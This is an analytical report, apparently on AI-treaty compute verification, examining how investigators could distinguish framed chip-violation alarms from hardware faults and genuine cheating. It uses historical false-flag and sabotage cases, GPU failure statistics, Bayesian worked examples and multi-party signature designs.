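During the Korean War, unlike in the disputes over Iran, the accusers controlled the places that investigators wanted to see. In February 1952 North Korea and China said that American aircraft were spreading plague, cholera and other diseases by dropping infected insects and animals. They displayed insects and containers, and published confessions by captured American airmen, who retracted them after being released.

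The United States denied the charge and asked for an investigation by the International Committee of the Red Cross. The committee and the World Health Organization offered help, but China and North Korea did not let them investigate. In July the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council proposal for a Red Cross inquiry. A commission led by the British biochemist Joseph Needham visited that summer and supported the accusation. It relied heavily on specimens, witnesses and scientists that its hosts provided, so it had little chance of discovering that the hosts had staged a site.

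Evidence of staging appeared 46 years later. Weathersby (1998), in *Deceiving the Deceivers*, and Leitenberg (1998), in *New Russian Evidence on the Korean War Biological Warfare Allegations*, analysed 12 Soviet documents that a Japanese newspaper had obtained. In them, former Soviet advisers described helping North Korean officials create false areas of infection for visiting investigators. One adviser said the Koreans had infected prisoners awaiting execution. In May 1953, the Soviet leadership told Mao Zedong that the accusations were fictitious and that it had been misled.

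There were also reasons to doubt the documents. The newspaper had only hand-copied text, with no photographs of the originals. Endicott and Hagerman, whose book *The United States and Biological Warfare* (1998) argues that the American attacks did happen, questioned whether the documents were authentic. The papers also date from the power struggle after Stalin's death, when Soviet officials had reasons to blame one another. Weathersby and Leitenberg argued that forgery was very unlikely because the documents were detailed and fit what historians knew from other sources.

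More support came from a memoir by Wu Zhili, who had run health services for the Chinese forces in Korea. A Chinese magazine published it in 2013. Wu called the affair a false alarm. In his account, soldiers reported insects on the snow and commanders took the reports seriously. Specialists then found no evidence of an attack, but the government had already publicly accused the United States.

Most historians outside China and North Korea now accept that the charge was false, but China has never withdrawn it. If Wu is right, the affair began as an honest mistake, and people later fabricated evidence to defend it. Under an AI treaty, a government might similarly believe a false alarm caused by an ordinary fault, accuse a rival and then be tempted to fabricate evidence. Its officials would not need to tamper with the rival's chips if they could produce a supposedly captured chip or intercepted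 report and prevent anyone neutral from examining it.

### The CIA's flawed weapon drawings

Early in 2000 the CIA used a Russian engineer to deliver drawings of a nuclear-weapon component to Iran's mission in Vienna. American experts had put flaws in the drawings to mislead Iranian weapon designers and waste their time. The journalist James Risen described the operation in his book *State of War* (2006), and many more details emerged in January 2015 at the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer whom a jury convicted of leaking it.

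If Iran had kept the drawings, inspectors might have found them years later and taken them for evidence of an Iranian weapons project, although the CIA had not set out to fool inspectors. In February 2015 Bloomberg quoted diplomats who said the trial might lead the IAEA to reassess some of its evidence. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, told Bloomberg that a hostile intelligence service could plant a "smoking gun" for inspectors to find.

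Iran had long said that documents in the case against it were forgeries. The operation gave this defence more weight because it proved that an intelligence agency had made false nuclear documents and delivered them to Iran. It did not prove that any particular document in the IAEA's files was false, and no public evidence shows that these drawings became part of the case.

The IAEA finished that investigation in December 2015 and concluded that Iran had pursued coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. The Arms Control Association describes some evidence that did not depend on intelligence documents. Iran admitted working on a relevant type of explosive technology, though it said the purpose was conventional. At the Parchin military site, samples and satellite images did not support Iran's account of how it had used a building. However, the agency had already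 decided that some signs of research into neutron-producing devices were weaker than it had once thought. The Board closed the investigation without publicly ruling on which documents, if any, were forged.

Inspectors may face more doubtful material in future. In November 2026 Iran complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press. Such a large reward could persuade a genuine witness to come forward, but it also gives people a reason to invent information.

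### Evidence from outside the contested site

Neither denials by the accused states nor repeated appeals to the original evidence could settle these disputes. When investigators made progress, they had usually found evidence that neither a saboteur at the site nor the state controlling it could easily have arranged.

| What helped investigators | Why it was hard to arrange | Possible equivalent for AI chips |
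|---|---|---|
| Used centrifuge parts from Pakistan | Iran did not control them | Chips from the same batch in another country |
| Uranium from an Iranian laboratory | It had been under IAEA seal since 2003 | Chip logs that the monitoring body had sealed before the alarm |
| Photographs of cameras at Turquzabad | They were already public, according to the IAEA | Satellite images or electricity records |
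| Soviet messages about Korea | The writers did not expect outsiders to read them | Internal records of the government behind a framing |

The last kind of evidence is the least useful in a crisis because governments rarely release it until decades later. The other kinds could be available much sooner if the parties had agreed to preserve and share them.

Their value also depends on who controls access. China and North Korea kept neutral investigators away from evidence they had chosen to publicise, which is hard to excuse. Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors after military attacks is more ambiguous, because Iran may fear that information about its sites would help an attacker. A state accused by its own chips could have a similar reason to keep a rival's experts out of its data centres, even if it had nothing to hide about the alarm. Records already held outside the data centres would let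 it answer at least part of the charge without admitting those experts.

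## How can a framed alarm be told apart from a fault and from cheating?

Ordinary faults would cause most alarms from a large data centre, because chips often fail without any interference. Investigators would therefore first check whether an alarm fits the usual pattern of chip failures. If it doesn't, they would have to distinguish cheating from framing, which is harder because a competent framer will imitate the signs of cheating.

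### How often large clusters fail

The best-known figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and attributes 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times.

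*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, which averaged 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. The Llama 3 rate was about 3.8, with eight GPUs to a server, so reliability had improved. At the 2.3 rate, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 50 minutes, but the paper gives one every 18 minutes. Either failures grow faster than the number of chips or the two figures count different things.

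Reported failure rates depend heavily on what an operator counts as a failure. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a ByteDance system that detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, plus 5,948 implicit ones, in which performance suffered without any error message. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on 504 newer B200 GPUs. ByteDance's daily rate per GPU was about 80 times higher, probably more because the definitions differed than because the chips were worse. If a treaty set a tolerance for failures without defining them, states could likewise report rates that aren't comparable.

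These figures describe interrupted computing jobs, so they are only a rough guide to how often chips would fail to send reports. But some of the faults would certainly stop a chip from reporting. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, an American research system, in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. The most failure-prone hardware part was the GPU System Processor, which starts and manages the GPU. Across Delta's 848 A40 and A100 GPUs, it failed about 2.5 times a day, nearly always without warning, and the affected GPU then stayed out of action until someone reset it or restarted the machine.

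### Errors that leave no message

In silent data corruption, a hardware fault produces a wrong result without an error signal. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the cause is usually a hidden defect that shows up only under certain conditions or after long stress. A chip with such a defect can pass every factory test. *Cores that don't count* (2021), a Google paper, described processor cores that passed factory testing and later made occasional errors.

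Meta (2025) puts the rate of silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older problem of stray bit flips. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that silent corruption could affect Gemini training every week or two. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six of the interruptions to Llama 3's training to silent corruption, and that heavy training can bring out defects that factory stress tests would miss.

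If a chip miscalculated the hash of its own firmware during attestation, it would report a value that was not on the approved list, and no log would show the cause. To the monitoring body, the chip would appear to be running unauthorised firmware.

Operators find these faults by repeating the work. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions, all caused by silent corruption or other numerical errors, to seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring values out of the model's two trillion had jumped above ten million. Meta now has a test that runs the same short training job on many machines, with every source of randomness switched off, and compares the saved models. A machine whose result differs from the rest is probably faulty. Treaty inspectors could similarly test a chip that had failed its check by making it calculate the same hash thousands of times.

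If a suspect chip passes every repeat test, investigators can't conclude that someone tampered with it. Meta warns that some silent errors will not reappear on demand, because they depend on the data, the voltage and the temperature.

The form of an error may also help. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a detailed model of a data-centre GPU and recorded which bits tend to flip together and how the errors line up with the groups of threads that the chip runs at once. An error unlike any in such a catalogue would deserve a closer look. But the catalogue comes from simulation, and a framer could copy the errors in it.

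### What faults look like as a group

Inspectors can learn little from one failed chip, but a few hundred failures have a pattern. The clearest feature of ordinary faults is that a few bad parts cause most of the problems. On Delta, a single GPU produced 99 per cent of one type of memory error, and one such error lasted 17 days. At Lablup's site, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators took a server out of use. If inspectors move a faulty chip to another rack, the fault should usually go with it.

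Ordinary faults also tend to follow physical conditions. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day because the chips adjusted their speed in the midday heat. Some devices start making errors only after months of use. Manufacturing differences also affect faults, so chips from one batch may fail in similar ways.

Failures would suggest deliberate tampering if they all happened at one site, came at a politically useful moment, or affected only the security functions while the rest of the chip worked normally. Each of these patterns can also have an innocent cause. Delta had eight system-wide outages during the study, one of them after a tornado disturbed the power supply. Salpekar and colleagues had a series of storage failures caused by a bug in the drives' firmware, and a similar bug in a guarantee processor could make every chip that received an update fail on the same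 day. Even a fault confined to security functions can be natural. One faulty core at Google miscalculated a standard encryption method so consistently that it could decrypt its own output, although other cores could not.

Investigators would also check for more failures than chance would explain. The hypothetical data centre described earlier averages 50 failed reports a day. If failures were independent, the daily number would have a standard deviation of about √50, or 7, so a day with 80 failures would be more than four standard deviations above the average. A saboteur who caused only five extra failures a day would not stand out on any one day, but over 30 days the expected total would be 1,650 instead of 1,500, which is almost four standard deviations higher. Real failures come in clusters, so investigators would need to set higher thresholds for suspicion, and ageing chips could cause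 a similar increase.

No single warning sign covers every type of fault. Lablup compared 751 measurements from the period before ten GPU failures and found none that stood out consistently. It also describes a storage problem that appeared when 60 servers worked together but not in tests with two to four. Five organisations had to pool their data to diagnose it. An inspector who tested a handful of chips from a suspect site could miss such a fault and wrongly conclude that the hardware was sound.

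### Stuxnet, a sabotage that passed for wear

Stuxnet shows how long deliberate damage can be mistaken for ordinary failures. This malicious program attacked the controllers that ran the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. The centrifuges were an old, unreliable design, and their operators were used to seeing them break.

The first version took advantage of this. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them to the operators in a loop while it raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It could have destroyed hundreds of them at once, but it monitored them closely and stopped before that happened, which suggests that its makers wanted the rotors to wear out early without giving engineers an obvious cause to find. Someone submitted a sample to a virus-scanning website in 2007, but no security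 company understood what it was.

A simpler version of Stuxnet followed in 2009, and about once a month it drove the centrifuge rotors far above or below their normal speed. Around the end of that year, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) compares this with a normal breakage rate of up to 10 per cent a year. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges at its peak, so it might have lost some 870 in a year anyway. Losing 1,000 within a few months was more than expected, but perhaps not enough to prove sabotage.

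The location of the damage also fit more than one cause. At least 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant had serious trouble, while the part next to it ran fairly well. Albright and colleagues considered whether Iran had built the damaged part from badly made components, but this would not explain why the machines had worked for months before failing. The other part might have escaped damage because it used different control equipment, which Stuxnet would not have attacked.

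Stuxnet's code was much better evidence than the breakages. In 2010 a Belarusian security company came across the newer version, which was less carefully hidden. It contained a motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, almost exactly the design frequency of Iran's centrifuges. This left little doubt about the target, but the code could not show how much damage Stuxnet had done. Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation" for the losses, and Langner cautions that the problems at Natanz could have had another cause.

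A framer wants suspicion to fall on the host, whereas Stuxnet's makers wanted nobody to suspect anyone. The framer therefore needs failures that are too frequent or too well timed to seem accidental, but that show no trace of an outsider. Stuxnet's makers hid their own involvement for years. The replayed readings worked because the operators' screens depended on the controllers that Stuxnet had taken over. Langner points out that staff could have heard the rotors slowing down and speeding up if they had taken off their ear protection. The equivalent in a data centre would be a power meter or temperature sensor that has no connection to the chips' own software.

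### Separating framing from cheating

Once investigators have ruled out a fault, the report's signature does little to help them tell cheating from framing, because a cheating state's chips and a framed state's chips can both produce a valid signature. The table lists other evidence they might collect and what they would expect to find under each explanation.

| Evidence | Genuine cheating | Ordinary fault | Framing | Unauthorised run |
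|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on a violation report | Valid | Seldom valid, unless software miscounts permitted work | Valid if the framer has the key or controls what the chip measures | Valid |
| Power and network records | Fit a forbidden run, unless the host altered them | No such run | No such run, unless the framer carried one out | Fit a forbidden run |
| Records of declared work | Too many chip-hours unaccounted for, or false entries | Repeat runs agree, except on faulty parts | Declared work fills the time, unless the framer ran a real job | Some chip-hours unaccounted for |
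| Physical traces | Signs of long or repeated work on the chips, or none | Wear, or the same defect in similar chips | A brief break-in, an added part, altered firmware, or none | Usually none |
| Access logs | Authorised staff, or missing entries | Nothing unusual | An unexplained visit or login, or an insider's normal one | A misused or stolen account |
| Duplicate reports | None, unless the host forges a denial | None, or identical copies | Conflicting reports if someone copied a key | None |
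| Who raised the alarm, and when | Routine monitoring or a whistleblower | Routine monitoring, often after an update or in hot weather | Often a rival or a leak, at a useful moment | Routine monitoring, at any time |
| Host's response to a request for access | Often delay, narrow limits or a clean-up | Usually cooperation | Usually cooperation, unless it fears spying | Cooperation, or delay from embarrassment |

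The records of declared work can give an innocent state something close to an alibi. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a system of "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and the verifier repeats a sample of that work in a separate data centre that both sides trust. The verifier then checks whether enough computing time is left over for a violation:

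unexplained chip-hours = number of chips × hours − verified chip-hours

Suppose an alarm indicates that a site with 10,000 H100s carried out a training run of 10²⁶ operations in the past 60 days. With every chip working at its full speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run would need about 14 million chip-hours. The site had 14.4 million available. If the verifier can confirm that 12 million of those went to permitted work, only 2.4 million are left, about a sixth of what the run required. Either the alarm is false or most of the run took place somewhere else.

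This is a strong defence, but the tools for it don't fully exist. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, which is how to recognise code and data that a cheating host has designed to pass the repeat runs. The defence also depends on the state having kept good records, because a state that had kept no register would look the same as one that had destroyed it.

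Power records are more useful for clearing a state than for convicting it. Training a large model takes a lot of electricity, so low consumption is strong evidence that no such run took place, but high consumption could come from any large computing job, permitted or not. Large training runs do produce a distinctive pattern of power use, because thousands of chips pause together, for example while the system saves its progress. During Llama 3's training, such pauses could change the data centre's consumption by tens of megawatts in an instant, and the electricity company would have a record of that. But Scher and Thiergart think that identifying a job from its power use would probably be difficult when a government is trying to disguise it, and Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, note that a state could mask a data centre's consumption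 or place the centre inside a power station.

Interviews with staff can also provide evidence. A large forbidden run needs engineers to prepare the data, start the job and repair it when it breaks, so a cheating government would have to keep many people quiet, while a framing might involve only one person at the site. If the staff all say they know of no such run, that helps the accused state a little, although Baker and colleagues point out that the value of interviews depends on how well the staff can lie.

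### What each item would cost to fake

The timing of an alarm is the easiest evidence for a framer to arrange. The framer can choose the day, leak the report through a newspaper and hide its own government's role. An unusually convenient moment is therefore some evidence of framing, but an ordinary one is very little evidence against it. People who know about a genuine violation may also choose to reveal it just before a summit.

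Physical traces are also easy to plant, at least for an insider, who needs only a few minutes and a drill. Access logs are about as easy to falsify if the insider has an administrator's password, but considerably harder if copies go straight to another organisation. Producing a valid signature takes more skill and either access to the hardware or a stolen key. A framer who uses a stolen key must also stop the real chip from reporting, or its reports may conflict with the forged ones.

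A framer cannot control how the host responds to a request for access, but can make a bad response more likely. The framer might trigger the alarm at a building that also houses military work, or at a time when the state is refusing all visitors after an attack, as Iran did. The host's response is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it seems. A refusal is stronger evidence if the inspection was designed to protect the host's secrets, such as one by a neutral team that reports only whether the charge is true.

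Computing is the most expensive evidence to fake, because a framer would generally have to run the job to make the power and network records match a false charge. Fourteen million chip-hours would cost $28 million at the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, and the owner would almost certainly notice that its chips were busy. But running a stolen or untested model might take only a few chips for an afternoon, and an intruder could actually do that. So the smaller the alleged violation, the more seriously investigators should consider that someone staged it.

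The number of matching records matters less than the number of people who would have had to cooperate to falsify them. If one administrator can edit the job register, the door log and the camera archive, those three records count as one piece of evidence. A meter reading from the electricity company adds more than a fourth log from the same computer.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine evidence of this kind. For each explanation, the investigator multiplies its prior probability, meaning its probability before the new evidence, by the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation were true. Dividing by the total makes the results add up to 100 per cent:

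new probability = (prior probability × chance of the evidence) ÷ (sum of these products over all explanations)

Suppose 40 chips send validly signed reports that they are running a model that has not passed its safety tests, and the host denies it. The numbers that follow are invented and, for simplicity, leave out the unauthorised run.

| | Fault | Cheating | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 90% | 8% | 2% |
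| Chance of these signed reports | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Probability after the reports | 2% | 85% | 13% |
| Chance that power and network records show no matching workload | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Probability after both | 10% | 24% | 66% |

In the first step, the products are 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0009 for a fault, 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 for cheating and 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 for framing. They add up to 0.0469, so the probability of cheating is 0.04 ÷ 0.0469, or about 85 per cent. The signed reports nearly rule out a fault and make cheating by far the most likely explanation. The power and network records then reverse the result, because a state that had run the model would seldom leave records showing that it hadn't.

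The chance of 0.001 for a fault is a guess at how often a single software error would make all 40 chips send false reports. Because one error could affect them all, the 40 identical reports are not independent evidence. If the chips failed independently, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending a false report, the chance that a given 40 would all do so would be far lower, at 10⁻¹²⁰.

The second step depends on what the framer could do. Suppose that anyone capable of framing this state would almost certainly have run a real workload to support the false charge. Records that show no workload would then be as unlikely under framing as under cheating, so their probability under framing falls from 0.9 to 0.05. The updated probabilities are about 26 per cent for a fault, 64 per cent for cheating and 10 per cent for framing. The records raise only the probability of a fault. Cheating remains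 between six and seven times as likely as framing, because workload records cannot show whether the state or an intruder ran a job.

The accused state would be in the worst position if such a framer had acted and the records did show a workload. If the chance of the records showing one is 0.95 under both cheating and framing, and 0.1 under a fault, the probability of cheating would be 87 per cent and that of framing 13 per cent, almost the same as before anyone looked at the records. Investigators would then need evidence about who started the job, such as login records or how the model reached the chips.

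The result also depends on the priors, and there is no history of such framings from which to estimate how common they are. If the prior for framing were 0.2 per cent instead of 2, with the difference added to cheating, the final figures in the first version would be 21 per cent for a fault, 65 per cent for cheating and 14 per cent for framing. Two honest investigators could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the state was probably guilty. Further evidence that was much more likely under one explanation than another would bring their conclusions closer.

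Forty H100s use roughly 40 kilowatts, or 0.4 per cent of the load of a 10-megawatt data centre. A meter at the gate could not show whether they were in use, so the chance of 0.9 makes sense only if the site has trustworthy meters on individual racks. Multiplying the two chances is valid only if no single person could have falsified both the chip reports and the meter readings.

### The planted clue in Olympic Destroyer

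Planted evidence can expose a framer if it contradicts something the framer overlooked. This happened with Olympic Destroyer, the malware used in the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics.

Talos, Cisco's security research group, found clues that pointed to several different groups. When the program wiped a large file, it erased only the first 4,096 bytes, as did earlier software from an offshoot of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. It also shared 18.5 per cent of its code with a tool used by APT3, a group linked to China, but that tool was based on a free program that anyone could download. Another function had previously appeared only in software from a second Chinese group. Talos concluded that the available evidence was contradictory and did not name a culprit.

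The most convincing clue was in the Rich header, a hidden block of data that programs built with Microsoft's software tools usually contain. It lists the tools and their versions. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the header in Olympic Destroyer's wiping component was identical to one from the Lazarus offshoot. According to *The Olympic false flag*, published on Kaspersky's research blog Securelist, this and other similarities led them to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible. They went back to the header because the motive and some of the methods did not fit Lazarus.

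They then compared the header with the program itself. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a set of tools from the 1990s, but the program referred to a Windows file that did not exist when those tools came out, and its start-up code could have come only from Visual Studio 2010. Someone had copied the header from the older software. The researchers also found a second version of the wiping program that had a genuine header. It was apparently built less than two hours after the attack on hotels at the Games, and the attackers were probably in a hurry and forgot to replace the header.

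The forged header matched known samples perfectly, so it passed the obvious test, but it failed one that its makers had not prepared for. A forged chip report could fail in the same way. It might list a firmware version that the site had not yet installed, describe more computing than the listed chips could do in the time, or imply that a model had arrived over a network link too slow to carry it. Checks like these take little effort and can expose a forgery even when every signature is valid.

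Even independent measurements contain errors, so one contradiction does not prove forgery. When Alpay and Alpay located a GPU by its reply times, one of their 169 measuring points recorded a reply faster than light could have made the trip. The other 168 agreed, which showed that this point's registered position was wrong. An investigator with only two conflicting records could not have told which to believe.

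Showing that the header had been copied weakened the case against Lazarus but did not reveal who had copied it. Talos also warned that a guilty government can point to mistaken accusations when it denies a true one.

### What a prepared framer could do

A framer who knows the investigators' checks can prepare for each one. The framer could choose a small violation, actually carry it out using an insider's account, and pick a site with poor records in a country whose government others already distrust. Every row of the table would then fit cheating or an unauthorised run. The accused state's best hope might be that the framer makes a mistake, like the forgotten header, or that someone involved confesses.

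Keeping some checks secret would make such preparation harder. The monitoring body could choose at random which chips to examine and which records to compare, and announce its choice afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous finding should lead to more intensive random sampling at the suspect site. The sampling need not be controversial if all parties can see that it was random. Secret methods are harder to accept, because an accused state cannot challenge a test that nobody will describe to it. Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty. Talos observes that the organisations with the best evidence about an attack may be the least willing to share it, for fear of revealing how they obtained it.

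The cause of some alarms will never be determined, and a treaty needs rules for those cases. Normal repairs will make them more common, because technicians usually fix a failed GPU by resetting it or restarting its server. The diagnostic data that Salpekar and colleagues rely on is held temporarily in the server's working memory, which a full restart would normally clear. They needed several hours to several days to trace some of their faults, even with complete access and no one trying to deceive them. Inspectors who arrived a week after an alarm might find that the data centre's technicians had innocently repaired the machines and left no evidence to examine.

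## Can a verification system be built so that no single party can forge a violation?

Engineers have known since the 1980s how to stop any one party from forging a signed report. They developed the method for seismometers that would monitor compliance with a ban on nuclear tests. The problem is harder for AI chips because a chip has to determine whether its use broke a rule, not just report what it recorded as a seismometer does.

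### The seismometer in the borehole

In the early 1970s Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, was designing seismic stations to check whether the Soviet Union complied with a proposed nuclear test ban. The stations would sit in boreholes on Soviet territory and send their readings to the United States. Gustavus Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1988) describes how he and his Sandia colleagues tried to make both governments trust the same data.

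The Americans, as the monitor, feared that the Soviet Union would replace the record of an explosion with one showing no explosion. The Soviet Union, as the host, feared that the sealed equipment would send out more than the agreed readings, so it insisted on being able to read every message. It also had reason to fear a forged record of an explosion that never happened. If the monitor wanted support from the United Nations or its allies, they would also need a way to judge who was telling the truth.

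In 1972 the only ciphers publicly known used a single secret key. Simmons and two colleagues had the station send its readings unencrypted, followed by a short code calculated from the whole message:

code = f(secret key, message)

The monitor knew the key, so it could recalculate the code and see whether anyone had changed the readings. The host could read the message at once but could not tell whether the code hid something. The monitor therefore gave the host the key afterwards, and the station switched to a new one. If the station sent its data in short blocks, the host had to wait for the key only about as long as a signal's round trip by satellite.

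This was enough for two parties who only wanted to satisfy themselves. But suppose the monitor showed the United Nations a record of an explosion on 3 March, with a valid code. The host could reply that the monitor had written the record itself. Once the host had the key, it could also produce a quiet record for the same hour with an equally valid code. The code could not settle the dispute, because anyone with the key could have written either record.

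Public-key signatures, like those on a chip's reports, solve half of this problem. The United States would put the private key in the borehole package, which would erase the key if anyone tampered with it. The host and the United Nations would receive the public key, which would let them check every message but not forge one.

The monitor could still forge a violation, because it had chosen the private key and might have kept a copy. Simmons points out that this hardly matters if the monitor intends to respond alone, as the United States did in 1962 when it resumed atmospheric nuclear tests after the Soviet Union had broken a moratorium. It matters much more if the monitor has to convince others, because a host caught cheating could call the evidence an American forgery, and an innocent host could not prove that the evidence was forged. An AI treaty would have the same problem because Nvidia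 alone controls its root key.

### Three signatures on one reading

The team at Sandia considered a single key made from secret contributions by the host, the monitor and a third party, so that none of them would know the whole. The logic was sound, but all three would have had to trust the same piece of equipment. The team therefore let each party build its own signing device and connected the devices in a chain:

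1. The sensor passes its reading to the first party's device, which signs it with a key that only that party knows.
2. The second party's device signs the result with its own key.
3. The third party's device adds its signature, and the station transmits the message.

Everyone has all three public keys and accepts a message only if every signature is valid:

accept = host's signature AND monitor's signature AND third party's signature

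A monitor that wants to fake a report of an explosion can produce only one of the three signatures. A host that wants to disown a true report might publish its own private key and claim that anyone could have signed in its name, but the other two signatures would still be valid. The parties can use different ciphers, so a secret method of breaking one would not break the others.

Simmons summed up nearly two decades of this work in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). He concluded that no group could forge a message undetected unless it included every party, and that each party needed to trust only its own equipment.

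That conclusion rests on his opening assumption that the sensor itself is sound and deception can occur only in the handling of its data. If someone shook the ground beside the borehole, all three devices would correctly sign a record of a false event. This is tolerable for a seismometer, because the lack of a matching tremor at more distant stations would expose the fake. For an AI chip, the assumption excludes the most convenient way to frame a state, which is for an intruder to run a forbidden job on the chip. The chip would accurately report that job, and the signatures would confirm the report no matter how many parties signed it.

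Prior approval could close part of this gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals in which a large training run starts only after all the required parties have signed for it, like the rule that two people must act together to launch a nuclear weapon. A stolen password would then not be enough to stage a large forbidden run on monitored chips. But any party could hold up a rival's legitimate training by refusing to sign. Small jobs, which are the easiest to stage, would probably be exempt.

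Every party can read a seismic record and judge it, but a guarantee processor reduces confidential data to a verdict, and the other parties never see the data. If one processor computed a false verdict and two other devices only signed it, their signatures would show only that nobody had changed the message after they signed it, so each party's device would have to compute the verdict itself.

### Two guarantee processors that must agree

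Aarne and Petrie suggest a version of this for a world with two rival blocs. Each bloc would design and make its own guarantee processor to a shared specification, and everything entering or leaving an AI chip would pass through both processors. Their outputs would have to match. A hidden flaw in one processor could not produce a false verdict unless the other had a matching flaw, and countries outside both blocs could trust the result as long as they did not expect the blocs to conspire.

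The part that compares the two outputs still needs protection that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, and leave the details of connecting the processors for later work. They think the arrangement would be affordable even if it doubled the cost of security from, say, 5 per cent of a chip's price to 10 per cent.

In that example, the device locks down if the processors' outputs differ. Either bloc could then stop the other's chips by building a processor that gave a wrong answer on a chosen day. It could not forge a violation, but it could cause thousands of attestation failures in its rival's data centres, and the rival would be held responsible for them under a rule that treats failures as non-cooperation. Nested enclosures increase the risk if each has its own tamper response, because an insider with a drill would only have to reach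 the outer one to trigger a response.

### "Undetermined" as an outcome

A treaty could let the chip keep working when its processors disagree, instead of locking down, and have it report a third result, "undetermined".

| First processor | Second processor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | No violation | Compliant |
| Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Violation | No violation | Undetermined |
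| No violation | Violation | Undetermined |

One bad processor can now turn a correct result into an undetermined one, but it can never turn "compliant" into "violation", so a bloc acting alone can create only doubt. The damage depends on how the treaty responds to an undetermined result. If inspectors request power records and check both processors, the framer has gained little. If the response is a shutdown, the treaty is in effect treating an undetermined result as a violation.

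This arrangement also filters out faults. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each processor wrongly reports a violation once in 10,000 reports and that 10,000 chips report daily. With one processor per chip, the site would produce about one false verdict a day. With two, it would produce about two undetermined results a day, but a false verdict, which requires both processors on a chip to err together, only about once in 27 years. That holds only if their errors are independent, because two processors built to the same faulty specification would give the same wrong answer every time.

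The drawback is that a cheating state also benefits from doubt. If its own bloc made one of the processors, the state could make that processor report compliance every time, so none of its chips would produce a clear finding against it. An undetermined result therefore needs some consequence, and repeated ones should lead to closer inspection.

If two processors disagree, investigators may also be unsure which one was wrong. With three, they could usually identify the one that differs from the other two. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system with at least three small computer clusters inside the data centre. The host trusts one, the monitoring side trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each comes from a different supply chain and runs different software.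 The clusters separately repeat a random sample of the data centre's work and compare their conclusions before anything leaves the room.

Cankaya distinguishes three ways in which a check can go wrong:

- If the host cannot produce the data that match an earlier record, it has failed the check outright.
- If repeating the work gives a different output, the host may have described the work falsely or there may have been a technical problem, so someone investigates.
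- If the three clusters disagree with each other, they release no result and someone investigates the disagreement.

The last of these amounts in practice to "undetermined". Cankaya also wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate, partly because a malicious device could use deliberate faults to leak information one bit at a time. The same limit would help against framing, because a cluster that disagreed with the others far more often than the agreed rate would draw suspicion to its supplier.

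Cankaya says that investigations must reliably attribute a mismatch to either technical error or malice. The evidence won't always allow this, since an ordinary repair can erase the cause of a fault. A treaty therefore needs to allow a case to remain undetermined even after an investigation.

Under the first rule in the list, an intruder could make an innocent host fail the check by deleting part of its archive, without forging anything. The host could protect itself by keeping copies in several places, and the treaty could treat missing data as undetermined until someone found out how they went missing.

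### How many signatures should a charge need?

With more than two parties, a treaty can choose how many must agree. Suppose there are n parties and a verdict of violation needs signatures from k of them. Then

parties needed to forge a violation = k

parties needed to block a true one = n − k + 1

The second line follows because a verdict fails only when fewer than k parties are left to sign it. (Aarne and Petrie, discussing votes on rule changes, put the blocking number at n − k, which is one too few. If two of three votes are enough, a single dissenter cannot stop the other two.)

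The two numbers always add up to n + 1. Raising k makes forgery harder and makes blocking easier by exactly as much, so the only way to make both harder is to add parties. For three parties, suppose that each has a 10 per cent chance of being dishonest or compromised, independently of the others:

| Signatures required | Parties needed to forge | Parties needed to block | Chance that enough are bad to forge | Chance that enough are bad to block |
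|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring three signatures instead of two cuts the chance that forgery is possible from 2.8 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but raises the chance that blocking is possible from 2.8 per cent to 27.1 per cent. With only two parties, requiring one signature lets either party forge alone, while requiring both lets either party block alone.

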